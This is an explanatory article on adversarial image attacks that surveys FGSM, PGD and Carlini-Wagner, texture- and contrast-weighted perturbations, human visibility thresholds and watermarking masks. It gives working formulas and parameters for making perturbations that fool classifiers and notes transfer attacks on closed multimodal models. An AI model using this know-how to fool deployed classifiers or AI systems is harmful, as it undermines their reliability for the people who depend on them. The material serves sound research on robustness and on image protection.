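# Texture-constrained and wavelet-domain adversarial perturbations of images

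## Adversarial images and the argument for placing noise in texture

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that an image classifier mislabels it. An image classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort pictures into categories such as "ship" or "dog". The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who found that they could change a neural network's answer almost at will with alterations that people could hardly see. In one demonstration AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, labelled a set of photographs correctly but labelled every altered copy "ostrich". The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original. Papers often call it noise, which is a little misleading, since attackers compute it carefully and random noise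 of the same size has very little effect on the classifier.

Even a faint adversarial perturbation can be visible on a clear sky or a plain wall. Since at least 2018, researchers have tried to place the perturbation in gravel, foliage and other textured parts of a picture, or in its fine detail, on the theory that people will miss it there while classifiers still respond to it.

### How a classifier scores an image

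A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour image has three. Inception v3, one of the networks attacked in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. The network multiplies them by weights learned in training, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function, and repeats this through many layers. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, giving positive scores that add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" become scores of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is "cat".

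Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which is large when the correct class gets a low score. The training program calculates how steeply the loss changes with each weight (these slopes together are the gradient) and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. This gradient has one number for each pixel value, which is positive if brightening the pixel raises the loss and negative if darkening it does. The size of the number is how steeply the loss changes.

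### Measuring a perturbation

Attackers usually keep the size of the perturbation within a budget, written epsilon (ε). Size is commonly measured with an L_p norm, such as L_2 or L_infinity. The L_2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L_infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. A typical L_infinity budget is 8/255, which lets every pixel change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps between black and white.

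Neither norm depends on where the changes fall. For example, in a row of four pixels with brightness 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the left pair is flat grey and the right pair has strong contrast.

| Perturbation | L_2 | L_infinity | Effect on the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Everything brightens evenly |
| +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | An alternating pattern covers the row |
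| +0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | One dot appears on the flat pair |
| +0.1, −0.1, 0, 0 | 0.14 | 0.10 | An edge appears where the row was flat |
| 0, 0, +0.1, −0.1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | An existing edge weakens from 0.6 to 0.4 |

The last two perturbations are the same size by either norm, but one creates an edge and the other only softens an existing one. In a real image, an attacker can arrange hundreds of thousands of values in this way. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites an older demonstration in which images at equal L_2 distance from a reference look very different. It also notes that shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer but, for most images, a large one in any L_p norm.

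### Computing a perturbation

The quickest method takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the gradient with respect to the pixels. The formula keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel changes by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, so they compute the loss for that label and change the pixels to lower it.

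Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of such small steps to the way they add up. A unit in the network might multiply n inputs by weights of average magnitude m and sum the products. If each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n. For the 268,203 inputs of Inception v3, with ε at 8/255 and weights of magnitude 0.01 (a figure chosen for illustration), the sum grows by about 84. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically shifts by about 0.16, although the perturbation has the same norm.

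When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the handwritten digits a small network had been trained on, the network misclassified 5% of them. Computed perturbations averaging 0.058, about a fifth of that size, made the same network misclassify all of them.

A real network is not linear, so one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the attack starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

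xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns the image to the permitted region. Under an L_infinity budget the projection is just clipping. With ε at 0.03 and α at 0.01, a pixel that began at 0.50 can climb to 0.53 in three steps, and if the fourth step would take it to 0.54 the projection puts it back at 0.53. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no attack using gradients alone would do much better.

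FGSM and PGD spend a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and looked for the smallest perturbation δ that produces a chosen label t. Their L_2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

where Zᵢ is the logit of class i. The first term keeps the perturbation short. The second is positive as long as some other class outscores the target, and the constant c sets the balance between them. If c is too small the attack fails; if it is too large the search rushes to the target label and wastes distance. So the method tries a series of values for c by repeated halving, with thousands of optimisation steps for each. Raising κ above zero demands that the target class win by a margin, at the price of a larger perturbation. In an extreme case the researchers changed Inception's label by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel,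 a change that no one could see.

These attacks are old by the field's standards but still in use. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) builds an attack by blending the outputs of ten existing ones, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner.

All three need the network's weights to compute the gradient, which is called the white-box setting. An attacker without that access can compute the image on a different model, and it may also fool the target, an effect called transfer. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, images computed on one network fooled another at rates from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Transfer remains a problem for far larger systems. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 66.7% on five closed models that take both images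 and text, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6.

### Two meanings of "robustness"

Carlini and Wagner use "robustness" for a property of the classifier, namely how hard it is to find an adversarial image close to an ordinary one. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses the same word for an adversarial image's ability to keep its false label after compression, resizing or smoothing. "The method improves robustness" can therefore describe either a better defence or a better attack. Calling the first property "classifier robustness" and the second "noise tolerance" avoids the ambiguity.

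The 2018 paper illustrates noise tolerance with two altered versions of the same picture. Both are classified as "ship" with a score of 0.6, but one has a wider gap between that score and the runner-up's. After JPEG compression at quality 60, the version with the wider gap is still classified as "ship", at 0.5, while the other is classified as "dog", at 0.52.

The main way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial images made against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues formulated this as finding the weights that minimise the average loss when an attacker gives each training image the perturbation within the budget that maximises its loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their best network in 2017 classified 87.3% of untouched images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM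 and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Accuracy was higher, at 64.2%, on adversarial images made against a separately trained copy of the network.

Defences have improved since, but they reduce accuracy on untouched images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the set scores 93.6% on untouched images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at the same budget. The best ordinary classifier scores 99.5% on untouched images. Accuracy under an L_infinity attack is still the usual measure of robustness. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports it for its ImageNet classifiers at a budget of 4/255.

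### Who needs an invisible perturbation

Much of this research aims to expose weaknesses in classifiers or test defences, and invisibility matters less for those purposes than one might think. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and they found no compelling case. Someone pirating a boxing match can crop the video to get past a copyright filter, and the viewers won't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Invisibility is still an advantage, because a less visible attack may go undetected for longer.

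A better case has since come from the use of perturbations for protection. *DLADiff* (2025) adds one to portraits before their owner publishes them, so that anyone who adapts an image generator to the person's face gets badly degraded pictures. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey, covers similar work, including methods against the imitation of artists' styles. The target is a generator rather than a classifier, but the demands on the perturbation are stricter than in most attacks. The owner wants people to enjoy the picture, so visible damage defeats the purpose, and the unwanted user can clean the image first. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) tests its method against seven such cleaning procedures and describes the basic difficulty that a stronger perturbation protects more but is easier to see.

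### The argument for texture

Placing the perturbation in texture is supposed to ease that difficulty. Papers seldom set the reasoning out in full, but it comes to this:

1. People miss changes in the textured or finely detailed parts of an image.
2. A mathematical constraint can confine a perturbation to those parts.
3. Classifiers respond to what is there.
4. So a constrained perturbation can be both invisible and effective.

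Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, state nearly the whole argument. They complain that the Carlini-Wagner attack leaves easily seen marks on smooth backgrounds, and they contrast a patch of dense bubbles, which hides a perturbation, with the plain area beside it. The 2018 paper has a similar illustration, in which ten pixels change by the same amount in two copies of a photograph. The pixels are on a cluttered desk in one copy and on a black bag in the other, and only the change on the bag is noticeable. Both papers offer an example, which is weaker evidence than a test with viewers. The underlying effect is contrast masking, in which a pattern is harder to see when it lies on another of similar scale and orientation.

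The second step is the least controversial because it is a matter of how the attack is constructed. An attack can penalize changes in smooth areas more heavily, as *IAP* (2025) does when it hides a patch in a picture. It can also use a wavelet transform to split the image into coarse and fine parts and alter only some of them, as *WaveTransform* (Anshumaan et al., 2020) does with FGSM-style steps.

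The third step is more doubtful, and Luo, Lin and colleagues acknowledge some of the doubt. They cite studies in which fine detail that people barely perceive largely determines a network's prediction. They also cite work suggesting that adversarial perturbations need not lie in fine detail, and that coarse, visible ones are especially effective against defended models.

Even if all three premises hold, the argument also requires a change large enough to alter the classifier's answer but small enough for texture to hide. The linear calculation shows why such a change may not exist. FGSM is effective because it changes every pixel. If it is confined to the most textured quarter of the image, the shift of 84 falls to 21, other things being equal. To restore the original shift, the attacker must change those pixels by 32/255 instead of 8/255, and texture must then hide a change four times as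 large. The changes needed to fool an ordinary classifier are usually well within what texture can hide, as the lowest-bit attack on Inception suggests, but adversarial training removes much of that margin.

Some papers also claim that the constrained perturbation survives processing. The 2018 paper claims that its perturbations are both hard to see and able to survive processing, and its method widens the gap between the target class and the runner-up as far as a limit on visibility allows. The four steps don't support the claim about processing, because they concern a viewer and a classifier that receive the same unaltered file. JPEG compression shrinks files largely by discarding fine detail that people are unlikely to miss, which is where the argument places the perturbation.

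## Which image changes people miss

The first premise of the argument for texture combines two findings from vision science. People see very fine patterns poorly, even on a plain background, and they see a faint pattern less well when a stronger, similar one lies in the same place. Both findings are well established, but they hold only under certain conditions. Attack papers tend to leave out those conditions and treat any change that is high-frequency or in a textured area as invisible.

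### Fine detail and viewing distance

Vision scientists usually measure visibility with gratings, which are soft-edged stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. A grating's contrast is the height of the wave as a share of the mean brightness, so a grating of 1% contrast swings between 99% and 101% of the mean. A grating's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in one degree of visual angle, which is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. A viewer's contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the lowest contrast they can detect on a uniform background, so someone who needs a contrast of 0.5% has a sensitivity of 200.

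In *castleCSF*, Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) fitted one model of contrast sensitivity to measurements from 18 studies. Sensitivity to patterns of light and dark is highest at intermediate frequencies and falls off on both sides, while sensitivity to patterns of pure colour falls only towards high frequencies. Larger patterns are easier to see, up to a limit. Sensitivity also drops with distance from the point where the viewer is looking, most quickly for fine patterns.

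The frequency of a pattern on a screen, as the viewer sees it, depends on viewing distance. A screen with d pixels per centimetre, seen from v centimetres, shows about d × v / 57.3 pixels per degree. A 24-inch full-HD monitor has about 36 pixels per centimetre, so from 51 centimetres it shows 36 × 51 / 57.3 = 32 pixels per degree. The finest vertical stripes it can display alternate one light and one dark column, so each cycle takes two pixels and the frequency is 16 cycles per degree. If the viewer leans in to 25.5 centimetres, the monitor shows 16 pixels per degree and the frequency of the same stripes drops to 8 cycles per degree. Enlarging the picture to 200% also halves the frequency.

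### Noise on a plain background

Watson, Yang and colleagues (1997), in *Visibility of Wavelet Quantization Noise*, measured how well people see the noise from wavelet image compression. This compression splits an image into a coarse version and layers of detail at several scales and orientations, then rounds the numbers in each layer to save space. The rounding errors appear in the picture as faint noise.

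To imitate this noise, the researchers filled one layer of an otherwise empty transform with random numbers and converted it back into a small patch of image. In each trial, a viewer saw two screens in turn, one plain grey and the other grey with the patch added, and chose the one with the noise. Each screen lasted about a quarter of a second. A program adjusted the strength of the noise between trials. The threshold was the strength at which the viewer chose correctly 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This threshold is one form of the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that a viewer detects at a stated rate.

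A year earlier, in *Visual Thresholds for Wavelet Quantization Error* (1996), the same group had published a formula for the greyscale thresholds:

log Y = log a + k · ( log f − log(g · f₀) )²

Y is the threshold in grey levels, on a scale of 0 to 255, and f is the spatial frequency in cycles per degree. The fitted constants are a = 0.495, k = 0.466 and f₀ = 0.401. The factor g is 1 for horizontal and vertical detail, 0.534 for diagonal detail and 1.501 for the coarse version. For the finest diagonal detail at 32 pixels per degree, f is 16 and g · f₀ is 0.214. Their logarithms differ by 1.87. Squaring this gives 3.51, and multiplying by k gives 1.64. The threshold is therefore 0.495 × 10^1.64, or about 21 grey levels. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

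| Level at 32 pixels per degree | Frequency (cycles per degree) | Coarse version | Horizontal or vertical detail | Diagonal detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (finest) | 16 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 21.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

On plain grey at this distance, noise at the typical attack budget of eight grey levels is well below the visibility threshold in the finest diagonal layer and about at the threshold in the finest horizontal and vertical layers. In every coarser detail layer, it is at or above the threshold, usually well above. Noise is therefore harder to see in the finest layers, but the range in which it stays hidden is narrower than the term "high frequency" suggests.

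The thresholds are also less exact than they look in the table. They come from two viewers, and the formula is typically off by about a third. Noise is probably easier to see over a large area, such as a clear sky filling half a photograph, than in the test patches, which for the finest noise were only 16 pixels wide before any enlargement. When Watson and colleagues showed single wavelets instead of patches containing 64 of them, the thresholds were nearly twice as high, as one would expect if each wavelet gives the viewer another chance to notice something.

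A high-frequency change that is invisible at one distance can become visible when someone moves closer or zooms in. Suppose an attacker adds a one-pixel checkerboard to a plain sky, making alternate pixels eight levels lighter and darker. A checkerboard is the finest diagonal pattern a screen can show, so its visibility threshold from 51 centimetres is high, at about 21 levels, and the sky looks clean. At half the distance, or at 200% zoom, the threshold for the same file is 7 and the pattern is just visible. At 400% it is 2.8, and the checkerboard is plain to see. Watson's group tested this kind of enlargement by repeating each pixel two or four times in both directions, and the thresholds followed the number of cycles per degree whatever the pixel size.

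Sharper screens help the attacker only if the image is shown at its original pixel size. *Resolution limit of the eye* (Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk, 2025) gives a figure of 65 pixels per degree for a recent 13-inch tablet held 35 centimetres away. By the formula, the finest diagonal noise would need about 80 grey levels to be visible at that resolution. But the 299-pixel images that Inception v3 takes would be about three centimetres wide on that screen. If they are enlarged to 15 centimetres without smoothing, they have about 12 pixels per degree, and the threshold falls below 5 grey levels.

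### How one pattern hides another

The second finding is contrast masking. In *Contrast masking in human vision*, Legge and Foley (1980) measured how much contrast a grating needs for people to notice it on top of another grating. The grating to be detected, the signal, always had a frequency of 2 cycles per degree. The background grating, the masker, had one of seven frequencies from 1 to 4 cycles per degree and one of eleven contrasts from 0.05% to 51.2%. In each trial, three practised observers saw the masker twice, for a fifth of a second each time, and had to choose which exposure also contained the signal.

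With no masker, the observers needed a signal contrast of about 0.29%. Against a 51.2% masker of the same frequency, they needed about 4.5%, or some 15 times as much. For maskers of 3.2% and above, the thresholds followed a simple rule:

signal threshold = ( k(f) × masker contrast )^0.62

Here k(f) measures how well a masker of frequency f hides this signal. It is 0.0152 when the masker has the same frequency as the signal, 0.0050 when it has twice that frequency, and 0.0025 when it has half. Texture gives diminishing returns because the exponent is below 1. Doubling the masker's contrast raises the threshold by only about 54%.

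The rule gives a rough idea of whether texture can hide the fourfold larger changes that FGSM needs when confined to a quarter of the image. A masker at the same frequency as Legge and Foley's signal needs about 5% contrast to raise the threshold to four times its value on a plain background. It needs about 15% if it is twice as fine as the signal, and about 30% if it is twice as coarse. Plenty of foliage and gravel has that much contrast, which supports the premise that texture can hide these changes, at least when the scales are similar. Adversarial noise is usually much finer than 2 cycles per degree, but a similar rule seems to apply at higher frequencies. Legge and Foley cite exponents of 0.67 and 0.70 for signals at 4 and 16 cycles per degree on matching maskers.

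At low contrasts the effect reverses. A masker of 0.4% contrast and the same frequency as the signal made the signal about two and a half times easier to detect than on a blank screen. For wide gratings this happened with maskers between roughly 0.05% and 0.8% contrast, and only when the masker's frequency was close to the signal's. When the researchers narrowed the gratings to a strip three quarters of a degree wide, it happened at every masker frequency they tried, up to contrasts of 2 or 3%. Legge (1979), in *Spatial frequency masking in human vision*, had also found that thresholds did not simply rise with masker contrast, for gratings from 0.25 to 16 cycles per degree.

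Legge and Foley explain both effects with one curve. They suppose that a detector in the visual system responds to contrast r in proportion to

r^2.4 / ( r² + 0.0075² )

and that a viewer notices the signal when it raises this response by a fixed amount. At first the curve gets steeper as contrast rises, so a faint masker lifts the detector to a point where a small addition makes a large difference. Higher up the curve flattens, and the same difference takes a larger addition. For an attacker, this means that a barely visible texture, such as slight haze in a sky, may be a worse hiding place than no texture at all.

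### Turning thresholds into an allowance for each pixel

To use these findings, an attacker needs a numerical estimate of how much each pixel can change before people notice. The most developed methods for making this estimate come from digital watermarking, which *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) describes as hiding information imperceptibly in content so that specific algorithms can detect it. Like an adversarial perturbation, a watermark has to go unnoticed by viewers, and many watermarking systems adjust it using a just-noticeable-difference map. The appendix to *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024) describes a widely used version of this map, which has two parts.

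The first part is luminance adaptation, which depends on how bright the surroundings of a pixel are. The method takes a weighted average B of the surrounding 5-by-5 square, leaving out the pixel itself, and calculates

LA = 17 · ( 1 − √(B/127) ) + 3 if B is at most 127, and LA = (3/128) · (B − 127) + 3 if it is higher.

This allows 20 levels on black, 3 on mid-grey and 6 on white. The second part is contrast masking, based on how steeply the brightness changes at the pixel. A Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, compares the pixels on the left with those on the right and the pixels above with those below, and combines the two differences into a gradient C. The map then calculates

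CM = 16 · C^2.4 / ( C² + 26² )

and adds the parts together, with a deduction for their overlap:

H = LA + CM − γ · min(LA, CM)

In a plain patch of sky at brightness 180, the gradient is zero and H is about 4.2. At a cloud edge where brightness changes by 10 levels, C is 40 and CM is about 49. With an illustrative γ of 0.3, H there is about 52, twelve times its value in the plain sky. A change of 52 levels beside a faint cloud would be obvious, so H makes sense only as a relative weight, which is why watermarking systems multiply it by an overall strength.

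The formula for CM has the same shape as Legge and Foley's curve, which describes a detector's response. Thresholds depend on the curve's slope, but the map uses the response itself as the allowance. Its allowance therefore never dips for faint textures, and for strong ones it grows more slowly than the measured thresholds. The Sobel filter also misses one-pixel checkerboards. The pixels on either side of any point are identical, so the gradient is zero and the map gives this finest possible texture the same allowance as a flat area.

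Models also differ on how much change they allow in dark areas. A rule by Watson, which *Double Sided Watermark Embedding and Detection with Perceptual Analysis* (2007) reproduces, multiplies the threshold by the ratio of local to average brightness, raised to the power 0.649, so a region with a quarter of the average brightness has about 41% of the usual threshold. The map, by contrast, allows larger changes in such a region than in mid-grey. *Active Image Indexing* (2022), which uses the same map, justifies this by saying that the eye is less sensitive on dark backgrounds. People may therefore notice changes in shadows, particularly if someone later brightens those areas.

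The map is crude but seems to work. *CASIAL* (2026) compares watermarks made with and without a map at almost the same PSNR, a measure based on the average squared pixel change, so the perturbations had about the same L_2 norm. The map moved the changes out of smooth backgrounds and cut LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of visible difference, from 0.0202 to 0.0074. *Mask Image Watermarking* (2025) matched PSNR across several methods and found that a map removed visible marks more effectively than training against LPIPS did. *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026) used such a map to steer its watermark into complex textures.

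In *Pixel Seal*, Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) come closer to human judgement by scoring the visibility of watermarks with a model trained on a study of viewers. A score of 1 means that 75% of people would notice the difference. Their watermark scored 0.44 with the map and 1.34 without it. Some of that gain came from making the watermark weaker overall, since PSNR also improved, from 43.1 to 47.0 decibels. The effect of placement is clearer in a comparison with an older watermark, which had a better PSNR than theirs (53.7 against 48.9) but was more visible (1.07 against 0.34) because its changes were concentrated in a few conspicuous places.

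None of the map's formulas includes viewing distance. The same 5-by-5 square might cover a sixth of a degree of visual angle on a desktop monitor or, after enlargement, most of a degree. Souček and colleagues ran into this problem because their system computes the watermark at 256 by 256 pixels and then stretches it over the full picture. Marks that were invisible at the small size became easy to see at the large one, and some spread from edges into the flat areas beside them. To address this, the researchers calculated the map at full resolution and trained the system on enlarged images.

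### When texture does not hide noise

In the masking experiments, texture hid changes only under certain conditions, most of which the rule "textured means invisible" leaves out. *GreedyFool* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) measured texture by the standard deviation of brightness in a 3-by-3 square and penalized changes less where it was high. Its example was a small block of pixels altered by 100 levels, which stands out in a smooth area but is hard to find in a textured one. The standard deviation measures how much the brightness varies but not the direction of the pattern, and in a square that small it gives little information about the pattern's scale. The Sobel gradient has similar limits.

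In corduroy with vertical ridges, for example, both measures permit the same amount of vertical and horizontal noise. Watson's masking rule treats the two differently. It splits small blocks of the image into patterns of various frequencies and orientations, and raises the threshold for each pattern according to how strongly the image already contains it:

new threshold = the larger of m and |x|^0.7 · m^0.3

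where m is the threshold without masking and x is the strength of that pattern in the image. If m is 4 and the ridges give the vertical pattern a strength of 40, the threshold for vertical noise rises to about 20. The matching horizontal pattern has a strength near zero, so its threshold stays at 4. Horizontal noise of strength 10 would be visible on the corduroy, and vertical noise of the same strength would not.

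That rule probably exaggerates the difference, since it lets each pattern mask only itself. In *Model of visual contrast gain control and pattern masking*, Watson and Solomon (1997) built a model in which detectors for several orientations and scales feed a shared pool that dampens their responses. The model fitted existing masking data well. According to Watson's group, models of this type suggest that masking draws on a broad range of orientations, perhaps all of them, but only a narrow range of scales. A mismatch in orientation therefore weakens masking without removing it.

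Scale is the more serious problem. In Legge and Foley's experiment, a masker twice as coarse as the signal needed six times the contrast of one as fine as the signal to hide it equally well. A brick wall's strong contrast comes mostly from the edges between brick and mortar, which are many pixels apart, and the face of each brick may be almost smooth. These faces do little to hide noise that alternates from pixel to pixel, even though the wall looks busy.

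Colour can also make noise visible. *Watermark Anything* calculates its map of allowed changes from brightness alone, then copies it to the red, green and blue channels, doubling the allowance for blue. The map therefore allows strong reddish and greenish speckles on grey gravel, even though the gravel doesn't vary in hue. *castleCSF* treats light-dark, red-green and yellow-violet vision as three separate mechanisms and notes that masking behaves differently along each. On a plain background, coloured noise is harder to see than grey noise. Watson's group found thresholds about twice as high for red-green noise and about four times as high for yellow-purple noise. But making the noise very fine does not hide red-green much better than grey. Using high-contrast patterns, Ashraf and colleagues found that 18 viewers could on average resolve detail up to 94 pixels per degree in black and white,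 89 in red-green and 53 in yellow-violet.

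## Weighting noise by local contrast

In its simplest sense, texture is local variation in brightness. Neighbouring pixels differ a lot in a photo of gravel and hardly at all in one of a painted wall. Several attacks penalize changes to a pixel more heavily where the image is smooth than where it is textured, and search for the changes with the smallest total penalty that fool the classifier.

### A price for each pixel

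Later attacks often borrow or adapt the formula that Luo and colleagues published in 2018. For each pixel xᵢ, they take the 3-by-3 square around it and calculate the standard deviation of the nine values:

SD(xᵢ) = √( Σ (xₖ − μ)² / 9 )

Here xₖ runs over the nine pixels and μ is their average. The pixel's sensitivity is the reciprocal, Sen(xᵢ) = 1 / SD(xᵢ). The distance between the original image X and the altered image X* is the sum of all the changes, each multiplied by the sensitivity of its pixel:

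D(X*, X) = Σ |δᵢ| · Sen(xᵢ)

where δᵢ is the change to pixel i. The published formula has no absolute-value signs, but without them a brightened pixel would cancel out a darkened one.

On a wall with an SD of 1 grey level, changing a pixel by 4 levels incurs a penalty of 4 × 1 = 4. On gravel with an SD of 20, the same change incurs a penalty of 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. The attacker can therefore change twenty gravel pixels by 4 levels each for the same total penalty as one wall pixel.

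The formula is undefined where the image is perfectly flat, as in an overexposed sky or the black background of a handwritten digit, because the SD there is zero and the sensitivity is 1 divided by the SD. *IAP*, the 2025 patch attack, avoids this by adding a small number λ to the denominator. The choice of λ has a large effect on flat areas. With λ at 0.01 grey levels, a 4-level change on a perfectly flat patch gets a penalty of 400, which all but rules it out. With λ at 4, the penalty is 1, only six times the penalty for the same change on the gravel.

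The formula also overestimates how well texture hides noise. It treats a 4-level change on the wall and an 80-level change on the gravel as equally visible, because the SD is twenty times higher on the gravel. Under Legge and Foley's masking rule, twenty times the contrast raises the detection threshold by a factor of about 6.4 at most.

The value of D also does not indicate whether anyone will see the perturbation. Luo and colleagues let the user choose the limit, D_max, according to the image. For the 32-by-32 photographs of CIFAR-10 they chose 70, which they judged would not attract much attention. Because D is a sum over pixels, this limit does not apply to images of other sizes. A 299-by-299 image has about 87 times as many pixels, so the same average change per pixel would give a D of about 6,100.

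### Choosing which pixels to change

Within the limit on D, the attack widens the gap between the target class's score and the highest other score. Finding the highest score involves a maximum, which has no usable gradient where two classes tie. The researchers replace it with a smooth approximation:

max(x, y) ≈ log( e^(kx) + e^(ky) ) / k

For scores of 0.2 and 0.1, this gives 0.84 when k is 1, which is useless, but 0.2000005 when k is 100.

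The attack then has to pick the pixels. Trying every combination is out of the question, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 pixels from only 100. Instead, the attack ranks the pixels by

priority(xᵢ) = ∇ᵢ Gap / Sen(xᵢ)

where ∇ᵢ Gap is the gradient of the gap with respect to pixel i. The priority is how much the gap widens per unit of distance spent. Suppose that brightening a wall pixel by one level widens the gap by 0.002, and brightening a gravel pixel widens it by 0.0005. Dividing by the sensitivities, 1 and 0.05, gives priorities of 0.002 and 0.01. The gravel pixel goes first, although the classifier responds to it only a quarter as strongly.

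In each round, the attack changes the 20 pixels with the highest priority by 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 2.5 grey levels. It then recalculates the gradients and repeats until D reaches the limit. If every chosen pixel had an SD of 20, each round would add about 2.6 to D, and a limit of 70 would allow 27 rounds. On a wall with an SD of 1, each round would add 51, and the attack would pass the limit in the second round.

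This procedure doesn't limit how much a single pixel can change. The penalty for changing one gravel pixel by 100 levels is 5, the same as for changing 25 of them by 4 levels each. The single pixel would then be five standard deviations from its original value and would probably be visible as a dot, while the smaller changes would blend into the gravel.

### Adding brightness and colour

GreedyFool, the 2020 attack by Liu and colleagues, keeps the division by SD but adds other influences on visibility. They argue that a measure based on texture alone can conflict with the rest of what is known about human vision. Their cost for a changed pixel is

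Σ λ_c · Ps_c / SD_c

summed over the red, green and blue channels. The weights λ_c are 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue, so a change in green costs about five times as much as the same change in blue. Ps replaces the raw size of the change with an estimate of how large it looks. To calculate it, the method takes the luminance-adaptation threshold used in just-noticeable-difference maps, adds up 1 divided by that threshold for every brightness level the change crosses, and scales the result so that a change from black to white counts as 255. A brightening of 20 levels then counts as about 7 if it starts from black and about 33 if it starts from mid-grey. The formula thus inherits the map's doubtful allowance for dark areas.

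The search needs no gradients. Each candidate is a pixel position with a new colour. The attack feeds the altered image to the classifier, measures how far the score moves in the desired direction, and divides that by the contrast-weighted size of the change. The 2018 ranking used the same ratio, but with a calculated effect instead of a measured one. An evolutionary search over 60 generations of 200 candidates finds the changes with the highest ratios, and the attack applies them until the label changes. It fooled the classifier on all 1,000 test images.

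With no cap on the change to each pixel, GreedyFool altered a single pixel in eight of ten CIFAR-10 examples. One of these pixels changed by 210 out of 255 levels, for a weighted noise score of 0.34, while another changed by 125 levels, for a score of 0.65. Dividing by SD and giving blue a low weight can give a very large change a low score.

### Limits instead of prices

A hard limit on each pixel removes that problem. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, set one and also restrict the number of pixels that the attack may touch. They calculate one standard deviation from a pixel and its left and right neighbours, and another from the pixel and the neighbours above and below it. The smaller of the two sets the limit:

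σ = √( min( σ_horizontal, σ_vertical ) )

In a colour image, each channel value x may move only within x · (1 ± κσ), where the constant κ is 0.4 for CIFAR-10. Because the allowed change is proportional to x, it mostly makes a pixel lighter or darker without altering its hue. A completely black pixel can't change at all. A pixel with no variation in one of the two directions can't change either, so this rule needs no floor.

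Croce and Hein introduced the square root to give the attack more room in areas of low variation. It also means that a twentyfold rise in standard deviation raises the limit only about 4.5 times. This is much closer to the factor of 6.4 from the masking experiments than the 2018 formula's result.

The limits make the attack weaker. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 2.2% when the attack could change any 10 of the 1,024 pixels without restriction. When it could change 100 pixels within the limits, accuracy was still 27.6% under a version of PGD and 52.4% under a random search. The PGD version also left more visible marks than the random search with the same κ. Croce and Hein suggest that it pushed neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, which formed a conspicuous pattern even though each pixel stayed within its own limit.

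### A sharp edge between plain areas

Taking the smaller deviation is meant to keep noise off edges, which are the clearest case of high variation with little masking. Suppose a roof at grey level 51 meets a sky at 204. A sky pixel next to an upright edge has three dark pixels and six bright ones in its 3-by-3 square, which gives an SD of 72. A 4-level change there counts as 0.06, less than a third of the figure for gravel, so the 2018 ranking places noise at the edge first. But noise is easy to see there, because the sky beside the edge is plain and a speckle also breaks up a clean line.

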